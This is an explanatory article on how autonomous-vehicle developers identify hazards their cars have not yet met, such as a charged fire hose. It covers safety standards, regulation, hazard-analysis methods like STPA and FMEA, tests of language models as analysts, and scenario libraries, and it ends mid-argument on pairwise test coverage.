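# How developers of autonomous vehicles find and handle hazards their cars have not yet met

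## What a foreseeable but unseen hazard is

An autonomous vehicle drives with no human at the controls, and several companies now run such cars as taxis on public streets. Before a car carries passengers, its developers have to prepare it for dangers it has never encountered. Nobody could have predicted some of these, but many others, such as a fire hose lying across a street, are familiar to people who work on or beside the road, even though the developer's own cars have not yet encountered them.

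A car can often roll over a charged hose, one full of water under pressure, without crashing, but the danger is to other people. In Vancouver, a motorist drove through fire-line tape and over a five-inch supply hose, which burst and immediately cut off the crew's water, according to KelownaNow's *BC motorist drives through tape and over hose while crews fight fire*. The fire department said one length of such hose holds about 370 kg of water at 8.3 bar, flowing at more than 3,780 litres a minute. In Paso Robles, California, several drivers ignored the emergency vehicles holding traffic back and struck a supply hose, causing damage that delayed water to the fire, according to the television station KEYT's *Fire officials warn drivers to watch for driving over fire hoses* (2023). A struck hose can also whip or recoil and injure people nearby, according to the local news site SMNewsNet.

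### Hazards, insufficiencies and triggers

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, and an autonomous vehicle is a car fitted with one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rule for approving such systems, ties every ADS to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, weather, times of day and kinds of road the developer designed it for.

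"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in engineering than in conversation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), following the industry's main standard, defines it as a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's own hazardous behaviour. Strictly, when a car drives over a fire hose, the hazard comes from the driving, and the hose is part of the scene. People in the field also call the hose a hazard, which is harmless when the question is what a fleet has met. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) adds that a hazard stays latent until the context includes someone who could be hurt. A car that does not stop for hoses may drive for years without incident before it turns into a street where a crew is pumping and the hazard becomes an event.

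Nothing in that car has broken. Its sensors and computers pass every self-check, so the fault-finding methods that the car industry developed around the standard ISO 26262 would find nothing wrong. A second standard from the International Organization for Standardization, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), covers such cases. Engineers call its subject SOTIF, the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in what the system was specified to do or is able to do. The specification is insufficient if no engineer wrote down that the car must not cross a charged hose. If that rule was written down but the cameras cannot pick out a wet hose on wet asphalt at night, the performance is insufficient. A triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour,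 here the hose across the lane, perhaps together with the dark and the wet.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios an ADS may meet by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the resulting areas as follows and describe the goal as reducing the risk in areas 2 and 3.

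| Area | Scenarios | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Show by test that the system handles them |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Change the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Search for them, and show that the risk from those still unfound is low enough |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing directly; those that turn up in the search join area 1 |

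Scenarios can move from one area to another. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual route. A simulated layout makes the navigation software break a safety limit, which exposes an area 3 scenario. Engineers record it, which moves it to area 2. They then work out a remedy and demonstrate that the remaining risk is acceptable, which moves it to area 1. Developers never find every area 3 scenario, so they have to argue that a car is unlikely enough to encounter those that remain. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by an industry standards body, treats that argument as half of the standard's foundation and proof of safe behaviour in known scenarios as the other half. A second edition of the standard was at the working-draft stage at ISO in July 2026.

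Whether a scenario is "hazardous" depends on the ADS, and whether it is "known" depends on the developer. A hose across the road is hazardous for an ADS that would drive over it and harmless for one that stops in the right place. A scenario is known if the developer has thought of it and written it down, even if its cars have never met it. So a fire hose can be in area 2 for a company that has listed it without ever encountering one, and in area 3 for a company that hasn't listed it, perhaps because nobody there asked a firefighter. Most methods for finding hazards in advance move scenarios out of area 3 before a car meets them on the road.

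### Unseen by whom?

A hazard may be new to one company's fleet even though a competitor's cars have already met it. Fire hoses have been an example at least since a 2023 incident involving a driverless car in San Francisco. A new developer can learn about them from other companies' mishaps if those companies or the authorities publish enough detail.

Other hazards are new to every autonomous vehicle but familiar to human drivers. Fire hoses on the road were once among them. Judging by Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21708*, California's ban on driving over a fire department's hose has been in its present form since 1959, decades before robotaxis existed. Developers have to gather this kind of knowledge from statutes, crash records, firefighters, tow-truck operators and road crews.

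Some hazards are new to everyone, so developers cannot learn about them from any archive or profession. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) accept that developers cannot foresee every situation. They conclude that developers must keep monitoring the fleet after launch, correct the system when evidence shows that they underestimated a risk, and in severe cases take the cars off the road until they have fixed the problem. "Foreseeable but unseen" excludes hazards that are new to everyone and covers those that informed people could have predicted but the fleet has not met. The boundary is not sharp, because almost any hazard looks predictable after it has caused an accident.

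### "Reasonably foreseeable" in vehicle regulation

Regulators use a similar phrase but have not defined it precisely. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping systems, an activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable." De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, point out that the regulation puts no number on either term, so a developer and an approval authority can read it differently. The regulation gives a benchmark for "preventable", the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, but none for "foreseeable". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that the developer must still show which collisions are foreseeable and that the ADS avoids them. The requirement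 also covers only collisions, and driving over a hose would probably not count as one.

The EU's 2022 rule is wider. It requires an ADS to be able to drive in "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in the ODD", and it defines critical scenarios to include conditions of exceptionally low probability, so rarity alone does not seem to excuse a developer. The ADS must also interact safely with emergency service personnel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rule in March but did not change that wording. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved common worldwide safety requirements and a shared validation method. A draft UN regulation on approving vehicles with an ADS is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on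 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

De Gelder and Op den Camp would settle the meaning of "foreseeable" by counting. In their proposal a scenario is reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of meeting it in real life exceeds a threshold. They take one category, such as another car cutting in, and estimate from driving data how many times an hour it happens (*n*) and how its parameters, such as speeds and distances, vary. They then look for the range of parameter values that satisfies

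*n* × (1 − *p*) = ε

where *p* is the probability that a given cut-in falls inside the range and ε is the chosen threshold, the hourly rate of cut-ins outside it. Suppose that cut-ins happen twice an hour and the threshold is one per thousand hours. The range must then contain 99.95% of all cut-ins, and the developer answers for every one of those.

This works for cut-ins, which are common and differ mainly in ways that a sensor can measure. It is much less useful for a fire hose, because a fleet that has never met one has no count to put into the equation, and the danger comes from what the hose is for rather than from an extreme value of some measurement. De Gelder and Op den Camp mention a different practice at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, whose researchers build new scenarios that may be absent from its driving data and still treat them as reasonably foreseeable. That seems the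 better reading for hazards like the hose. The test is what an informed person would expect within the ODD, whether or not the fleet has logged it.

### Subtle cases

Some unseen hazards are easy to detect. A sofa in the fast lane is strange and solid, and a car that has never met one can still brake for it. Subtle hazards are harder to detect because the danger lies in meaning, context, timing or combination, with no strange object or imminent collision to reveal it. Common measures of danger miss these cases. Time to collision, for instance, is the time left before impact if everyone keeps to their present speed and path. If a car drives over a hose at 20 km/h on an empty street, there is nobody to hit, and the car's record will show no sign of danger unless the software counts the hose as an obstacle.

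The danger may lie in what an object means. A camera might detect a fire hose, but the ADS also needs to represent that people depend on the water inside. A road flare matters because somebody put it there to warn of a crash or a closed lane ahead. The same hose can call for a full stop or a slow crossing, so classing every hose as a solid obstacle would not solve the problem. California lets vehicles cross a hose covered by jumpers, which are small protective ramps. Arizona's ban, in the Arizona Legislature's *28-897. Crossing fire hose*, does not apply when the fire official in command directs traffic over the hose.

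Ordinary things can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a delivery van may be double-parked just before a level crossing, with traffic queued on the far side of the rails. An ADS may have dealt with thousands of vans, crossings and queues, but if it pulls out round this van as it would round any other, it may stop on the track with no room to move forward. Covering every combination is hard because even fifty ordinary elements make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. A fleet that has encountered all fifty elements will have encountered only some of the sets.

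The car may also detect everything correctly but respond wrongly. For example, it may recognise the fire engine, the crew and the hose, but stop in front of the hydrant or in the lane that the next engine needs. Better cameras would not prevent this error, which is awkward for developers because stopping is also the standard remedy when an ADS cannot continue. The EU rule defines the minimal risk condition, the state the car should then seek, as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that blocks a fire engine could meet that definition, although the rule also requires the car to choose the safest possible place with regard to surrounding traffic.

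Subtle cases can drop out of a safety analysis early. Under ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, analysts set a hazardous behaviour aside if each hazard it leads to is either generally controllable or harmless. An analyst who thinks of the passengers, and of a soft object passing under the wheels, might well set the hose aside. Many technical standards define harm as physical injury, and driving over the hose can cause that only indirectly, to a crew or a resident waiting for water. Nolte, Salem and colleagues note that broader definitions include flawed interactions with emergency responders, and under those the hose stays in the analysis.

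### Why developers do not wait for the road

Finding hazards by driving the fleet on public roads is slow, because most of these hazards are rare. Betschinske and colleagues observe that the test distance needed to validate a highly automated system becomes infeasible if engineers derive it the way they do for driver assistance. Road testing also exposes the public to each hazard before the developer knows about it. For example, the first car to drive over a fire hose would do so during a real fire. Even then, the developer may not learn of a subtle hazard. The events that an ADS must record under the EU rule include detected collisions, emergency operation and system failures, and driving smoothly over a hose may not trigger any of them, although many developers record far more than the minimum. Road testing is still necessary, and Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could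 fully replace it.

The search for hazards therefore starts before any driving, when engineers work out from the system's design how it could behave dangerously. Developers then list scenarios and build libraries of them, consult firefighters and others who know the road, search for failures in simulators, and generate situations that no car has recorded. Next, they estimate how many hazards they haven't found, decide whether the car may drive, and plan for what they have missed. Some hazards still get through to the road, and these provide the best available check on the methods.

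## Deriving hazards from the design of the system

Long before a car drives, its developer has a description of what the car should do, which parts do it and how those parts exchange information. Safety analysts work through that description and write down how the car could behave dangerously. They need only documents, time and people who know the system, so they can start while the design is still easy to change. The fire hose is hard for them to identify as a hazard because hoses don't appear in a car's design documents unless someone has added them.

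### Methods that start from faults and deviations

Car makers are most familiar with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 requires. Analysts take one function of the car, such as propulsion, list how it could malfunction and combine each malfunction with driving situations. They rate each resulting event for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well the driver or others could avert the harm). A lookup table turns the ratings into a class. QM means ordinary quality management is enough, and classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures. The output is a list of rated events, each with a safety goal.

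The controllability rating alone can change an event's class. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, give the example of a car that produces unintended drive force while slowing at a junction, with someone crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts put the event in class B because the driver has a realistic chance to react. With the worst controllability rating, it would be in class D. A driverless car has no driver to react, so Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, give every event the worst controllability rating. They add that a SOTIF analysis uses the hazards from a HARA but not the classes. A low class therefore wouldn't exclude the fire hose, which would score very low on exposure.

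A fault tree works backwards from one bad outcome. To build one, analysts need a description of the design and a hazard, failure or accident that they already know of. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes how analysts put the outcome at the root, work out which events could cause it, join those events with AND and OR gates, and repeat this until they reach basic events. The output is the set of smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the outcome. For the hose, the root would be "car drives over charged hose", so somebody has to think of that hazard before analysts can start the tree.

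Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components. Using the same design description, analysts list how each component can fail and trace the effects in a table. They usually score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to rank the failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that these scores only show order, so their product has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. The ranking hardly matters for the hose, because no component fails and so the table has no row for it.

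Guideword methods help a team derive hazards from a system's design. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants, a team divides the design into steps or flows and applies a fixed list of words to each: no, more, less, reverse, early, late, other than. The team records the resulting deviations in a table with their causes, consequences and safeguards. For example, applying "late" to braking shows that the car could brake too late to avoid hitting something. The team still has to work out what the car might hit and why that matters.

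The older methods also make assumptions that don't hold on open streets. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, points out that FMEA assumes single failures and that fault trees assume independent basic events. The second assumption fails at the scene of a fire. Suppose one trip in 100,000 meets a fire hose and the road is wet on one trip in ten. If these were independent, one trip in a million would meet a hose on wet asphalt. But the fire crew's water wets the street, so nearly every hose in use lies on wet asphalt, and the true figure is almost ten times higher.

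### STPA, worked through for the fire hose

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a system's commands rather than from failed parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has been developing it since 2004. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), her premise is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. ISO 21448 deals with the same situation and lists STPA among its suggested tools.

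An analyst who applies STPA to a robotaxi first lists losses, the outcomes that the developer and the public will not accept. Death and injury come first, and in this example the list also includes firefighters losing water. The analyst then lists hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that lead to a loss if the surroundings are unfavourable. Two hazards could cause the loss of water: the car is driving over or stopped on a hose in use, or it is standing where the crew needs to lay a hose or reach a hydrant.

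Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give commands, which receive them, and what information comes back. The planning software commands the brakes, steering and motor. Cameras, lidar and the perception software send back information about the scene. Remote staff can advise the planner but see the street only through the car's cameras. Fleet managers can close an area to the cars if they hear about the fire. The fire officer in the road also belongs in the diagram, because a raised hand is a command that the car has to be able to receive.

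The analyst then checks each command for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines these as commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. A command can be unsafe in four ways, listed below for the planner's command "brake to a stop".

| How the command is unsafe | Example with the hose |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The planner does not command a stop although a charged, uncovered hose lies across its path |
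| Given when it does harm | The planner commands a stop that leaves the car on the hose or in front of the hydrant |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands the stop when the front wheels have already reached the hose |
| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The planner releases the brakes while the hose is still in use, or blocks the next engine's lane after an officer has waved the car on |

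At this stage the analyst ignores existing safeguards and assigns no probabilities, so a hazard cannot drop off the list for being rare. The drawback is that STPA cannot quantify the interactions it describes, as *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) notes.

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe command could come about. The missing stop could have several causes, each needing a different remedy. The cameras may not pick out a dark hose on dark asphalt. The perception software may detect a long, low object but classify it as flat debris that a car can drive over. It may label the hose correctly, but the planner may have no rule for hoses. Or the car may stop and request help, and a remote worker who cannot see the hose on a small video image may approve the path ahead.

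The analyst can then write a requirement that a car can pass or fail. For example, when the ADS approaches an uncovered hose across its lane at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, on dry or wet asphalt, it shall stop with its front wheels at least three metres short of the hose. It shall stay there until the hose is gone, ramps cover it, or the fire official in command directs the car across. The exceptions come from the California and Arizona statutes, and the developer would settle the distances with a fire department. Test staff can then lay a charged hose across a closed street and measure where the car stops. A second requirement has to keep the stopped car clear of hydrants and the fire engine's lane, because a car could meet the first requirement and still hinder the crew.

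### What the analyst has to know already

The rest of the analysis depends on the losses listed at the start. An analyst who does not know what the hose is for will list injury and perhaps property damage, and will then dismiss the hose as harmless. STPA has no later step that would correct this mistake.

A broader loss such as "the car hinders an emergency crew" would help. An analyst could take it from the EU rule's requirement for safe interaction with emergency services, without knowing anything about firefighting, and then ask how a car might hinder a crew. But answering that question takes someone who has worked at a fire, so developers interview firefighters.

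STPA is good at drawing many consequences from one fact. A firefighter will tell a developer not to drive over hoses. From that, an analyst can work out that a car might do so because its planner releases the brakes too soon or because a remote worker has a poor view. The firefighter is less likely to mention these causes, since a human driver's car has neither a planner nor a remote worker. The method also suits combinations of ordinary things, such as the double-parked van before the level crossing. The command to pull out is safe in nearly every context, but an analyst who checks each command in each context has a fair chance of finding the exception, provided that level crossings are on the list of contexts.

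In October 2020, Waymo said in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that it uses STPA. It called the method important for complex systems and said it may be better than traditional methods at spotting dangerous interactions, including those caused by a deficiency in the intended functionality. Waymo derived safety requirements for hardware from FMEA, fault trees and other hazard analysis. For the software that decides how the car behaves, it found existing methods insufficient in some cases and developed its own, which it made part of its release process. Waymo gave no example of a hazard that STPA had revealed. The statement is also weak evidence of how the company works in 2026, because Waymo's cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver when it was published.

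### Analysing triggering conditions

In STPA, developers start from a command and look for the contexts that make it dangerous. ISO 21448 also asks them to start from conditions on the road. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Clause 7 of the standard requires developers to identify functional gaps and the triggering conditions that expose them, and Clause 8 covers the resulting changes to the system. The standard does not settle how to identify these gaps and conditions. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a thesis with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, states that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Wan proposes a formal map of scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, from which software generates candidate conditions.

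Expósito Jiménez and colleagues did this work by hand for a small robot vehicle with four lidar sensors and an emergency brake, on a dry, one-way road with a stationary object at the end. They used a list of factors in ISO 21448 and a British taxonomy to build a database of conditions, from broad categories such as weather down to entries such as "heavy snow". They added one condition at a time to the road and discussed with the engineers how it might affect each stage of the function: sensing, interpreting the data, deciding and braking. Heavy fog, for instance, might look like an object to the lidar and make the robot brake unnecessarily. For each condition they recorded the cause, the consequence, ratings of severity and exposure, and a possible remedy.

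Heavy rain shows how a triggering condition does its damage. The robot brakes when an object comes within a distance

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² / 2*b*

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the most it could accelerate while responding and *b* its braking deceleration. With the robot's values of 50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If rain cuts the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the robot needs about 65 metres. The formula in its computer still contains the dry value, so it begins to brake at 40 metres and hits the object. No part has failed, and the sensors saw the object in good time.

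This procedure finds conditions that somebody has already put in the database. Adee and colleagues, most of them at the car supplier Bosch, tried to find others by looking for scenes that experts' suspected causes could not explain. They mounted four lidar sensors on a car, drove mostly on European highways and ran a neural network to detect other vehicles. They counted a miss when the network failed to detect a vehicle that people had labeled. Two experts drew a diagram of suspected causes of misses, such as objects that hide the vehicle, reflections and weather. The researchers used 80% of the data to calculate the probability of a miss under each combination of causes. They then searched the other 20% for scenes with more surprising results than chance would explain, at a 5% significance level.

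For missed vehicles, the experts examined 62 such scenes. They named a possible new triggering condition in 33 and found no explanation for the other 29. Heavy traffic and unusual vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each, and cars loaded on a trailer came up in five. Eight scenes had labeling errors, which are faults in the data and not conditions on the road. The researchers then added candidates to the diagram to see whether the number of surprising scenes fell. Adding traffic density reduced the number by about 25% for missed vehicles and about 50% for hidden vehicles, so the experts accepted it. They rejected the distinction between parked and moving vehicles because it made the diagram fit worse. They could not decide on highway versus city driving because the data held 199,645 points from highways and only 863 from city streets. The researchers tested only these three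 of the ten candidates, partly because the data had no labels for others, including cars on trailers.

The study is a useful correction to pure expert judgement, since the experts had left traffic density out of their diagram. However, it depends on labels to identify the network's mistakes. If the people labelling the data do not mark fire hoses, the network's failure to detect one is not recorded as a mistake. Even with a label, the data would show only that the network had missed an object, and nothing about the crew using the hose.

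### How much each method finds

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees in a controlled experiment with 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system, and had two hours per task. The researchers counted the safety requirements that each method produced and the types of requirement these covered.

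| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best and took longest, but the result is less decisive than it looks. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either the lists had nothing in common or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the column shows which method produced the longest list but little about what each one missed. The types came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured her method. Nobody compared the lists with real accidents.

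Hospitals provide better evidence on overlap and on missed hazards. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They formed two teams of five with the same mix of pharmacists, administrators and software developers. One team spent two hours on a guideword method called SWIFT, in which facilitators ask at each step of the work what would happen if, say, nobody obtained the patient list. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. Both teams had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of tasks.

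The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the FMEA team 72. Of the SWIFT team's 61, only 17 had a full match on the FMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. The SWIFT team fully identified none of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious and worth pursuing. The different methods and unequal time must explain part of the gap, but a change of people alone can produce one. Potts and colleagues cite another test in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and drew similar maps of it, but found few of the same risks. Analysts can also use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many risks neither team found.

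Both London teams largely missed poor communication between the service and patients' family doctors, which earlier investigations of real incidents had identified as a key problem. The analysis, like the diagram of tasks, stopped at the edge of the service. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood. The FMEA team raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the method. An analysis of an autonomous vehicle can fail in the same places, because its diagram tends to cover only the car and the hose belongs to another organisation.

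Shebl and colleagues compared the failures listed by two FMEA teams with reported incidents. The teams, at two hospitals in one English trust, had analysed the use of two antibiotics. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents over three years, and 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, which neither team had thought of. Twenty-two incidents are a small sample, and staff do not report everything. Still, an omitted dose resembles the subtle cases on the road, because nothing looks unusual and the harm comes later. The teams could have found it by reading their own incident reports, which takes much less effort than holding another workshop.

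### Language models as analysts

If different people find different hazards, a developer could add a language model as one more analyst. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT carry out STPA on an automatic emergency brake and compared its results with human experts'. They found ChatGPT too unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that with careful design it could outperform the experts. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report that models were highly accurate when they completed parts of analyses that engineers had built.

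According to Tetteh and colleagues, models used without safeguards cite standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The researchers built a tool that creates a blank entry for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, for every command in the control structure. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why no unsafe action of that kind applies, so it cannot skip one, as people often do. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also draws the control structure, and if it leaves out the fire officer, the tool will not create entries for the officer's commands.

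The largest test of language models against human experts concerns HARA. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects in which certified safety engineers had analyzed unintended drive force in a car. They held back 1,000 for testing and gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5, the malfunction and the driving situation. The models had to describe the hazard and then rate it. Another language model marked the descriptions against the experts' versions, after the researchers had checked its marks against those of certified engineers.

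The models were good at naming the people at risk, scoring above 0.9 out of 1 in 16 of 18 set-ups, but bad at describing how the event would unfold in the given situation, where the best score was 0.2. In one case, the model described a car accelerating on a straight urban road and hitting the vehicle ahead, but left out the downhill slope and the 33-metre gap in the experts' version. Both affect whether a driver could still avoid the crash. Wu and colleagues reasonably describe the models' hazard descriptions as often plausible, but the scores suggest that many of them could apply to almost any road.

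The models were worse at rating risk, and the best set-up put 53% of cases in the right class. On a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, no model scored above 0.261 out of 1, and a simple set of hand-written rules, at 0.171, beat five of the 18 set-ups. The most dangerous error is to put a hazard in the QM class when experts had called for special safety measures. The models made this error in 14.9% of such cases, and in 41.0% when the researchers told them to reason step by step first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documents than to assessing risk on their own.

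For the fire hose, exploring is the step that matters most. A language model has probably been trained on traffic codes, firefighting manuals and news reports about burst hoses, so it might supply a fact that a team of car engineers lacks. The benchmark cannot show whether it would, because every case already specifies the malfunction and the situation. To find out, researchers would have to give a model only the car's design and operational design domain (ODD), then count how many of the hazards already known from the road it lists.

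## Listing scenarios and building libraries of them

Engineers analyse a car's design to derive requirements, such as stopping at least three metres short of an uncovered fire hose. To check whether the car meets them, they need to test it in many situations, since a car that stops for a hose by day may miss it at night. They describe these situations as scenarios and keep them in a library so that they can test each new software version against the same set.

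### From a sentence to a test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, found that the usual development process places contradictory demands on scenarios. Experts have to be able to write and discuss them in ordinary language, but simulators and other test software need them as numbers in a machine-readable form. Engineers want ranges of values when they set requirements and single values when they run a test.

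Their solution describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario turns those words into parameters and gives each a range of values. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value. The table shows the fire hose example at each level, with invented figures.

| Level | The hose scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a city street at night, the car approaches a charged fire hose that lies across its lane. A fire engine stands at the kerb beyond it. |
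| Logical | Car's speed 20–50 km/h; hose diameter 40–130 mm; angle of hose to lane 45–90°; distance from hose to engine 5–30 m; street lighting 1–20 lux; surface dry or wet |
| Concrete | 40 km/h; 125 mm; 90°; 12 m; 5 lux; wet |

A logical scenario can also state how often each value occurs on real roads and how the values depend on one another. For example, Menzel and colleagues note that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. In the hose scenario, a developer who knew about fires would make the road surface wet in nearly every version.

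Meaning can get lost when engineers turn a functional scenario into a logical one. The functional scenario includes the word "charged", but no parameter in the logical scenario records it. An engineer could add a parameter for water pressure, but would have little reason to without knowing why the pressure matters.

A concrete scenario becomes a test once engineers add the behaviour they expect and choose a simulator or track to run it on. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out that the scenario alone leaves the outcome open, because it does not specify what the car under test will do. Whether the test can catch a subtle case therefore depends on how engineers define the expected behaviour. For example, a car that rolls over a hose fails if it was expected to stop three metres short of it, but passes if it was expected only to avoid hitting vehicles and people.

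The terms are not completely settled. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) describes a fourth level, "abstract", which other researchers have placed between functional and logical. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) addresses an ambiguity in "concrete", which can refer to the full trajectories of everyone in the scene or only to a list of fixed attributes. Two libraries of "concrete" scenarios may therefore hold different kinds of information.

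### The vocabulary of a road scene

Scenario writers can only combine the terms they have. Menzel and colleagues suggest taking these from documents such as traffic regulations and the German standard for building motorways. The choice of documents affects whether the terms include the hose, which appears in California's vehicle code but is unlikely to appear in a manual on motorway construction.

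Many researchers organise the vocabulary in layers. The German research project PEGASUS used a layered scheme for motorways, which Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended to city streets in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. The right-hand column below applies their version to a street with a fire.

| Layer | Typical contents | At the fire |
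|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, signs, traffic lights | The lane and its markings |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, street lamps, hydrants | The burning building, the hydrant |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadwork signs, fallen trees | Cones set out by the crew |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, loose objects | The engine, the crew and probably the hose |
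| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Darkness, wet asphalt |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic light states, messages between vehicles | A notice that the street is closed |

The hose is hard to classify. Layer 3 admits only kinds of object that layers 1 and 2 already contain, so a fallen tree belongs there but a hose does not. Layer 4 includes miscellaneous movable objects, and Scholtes and colleagues give balls and drink cans as examples. The hose could be classified with these, but nothing in that category would distinguish it from litter.

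The scheme is designed to leave out such distinctions. It describes only what anyone could physically observe and excludes goals, values and norms. This keeps the description independent of any particular car, so different companies can describe the same street in the same way. But in subtle cases the danger often depends on what the scheme excludes, such as the crew's need for the water or a fire officer's authority to wave a car across. The scheme can still include the meaning of traffic signs, because Scholtes and colleagues take it from German law and an international convention. They also allow annotations on objects, so a developer could mark the hose "do not cross", but only if someone already knew the mark was needed.

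Zhu's thesis *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), written in collaboration with Volkswagen, takes a step in that direction. She defines a machine-readable way to describe three kinds of difficult conditions: something is present or absent, it behaves in a certain way, or several things interact. In workshops, experts started from a driving scenario, worked out which manoeuvres would be hazardous in it, and asked which conditions could lead the car to make them. Engineers can add these conditions to existing scenarios after checking that the two are compatible. The double-parked van before the level crossing fits the third kind well, since each element is harmless alone.

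### Why the list explodes

If a logical scenario has ten factors, such as speed, lighting and hose diameter, and engineers pick five values for each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 concrete scenarios. At one minute per run, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run all the concrete scenarios for just one of hundreds of logical scenarios.

Engineers can shorten the list by covering only small combinations of factors, such as pairs, instead of combinations of all ten. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs. One test covers 45 of them. A pairwise covering array is a set of tests in which every value pair occurs at least once.

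Covering all 1,125 value pairs takes more than 25 tests, even though each test covers 45 pairs and 1,125 divided by 45 is 25. With only 25 tests, every pair would have to occur exactly once, so each value of each factor would occur in five tests. Any given test would then share its value for each factor with four other tests. These four would have to be different tests for each factor, because two tests that matched on two factors would repeat a pair. Ten factors would therefore require 40 other tests, but there are only 24.

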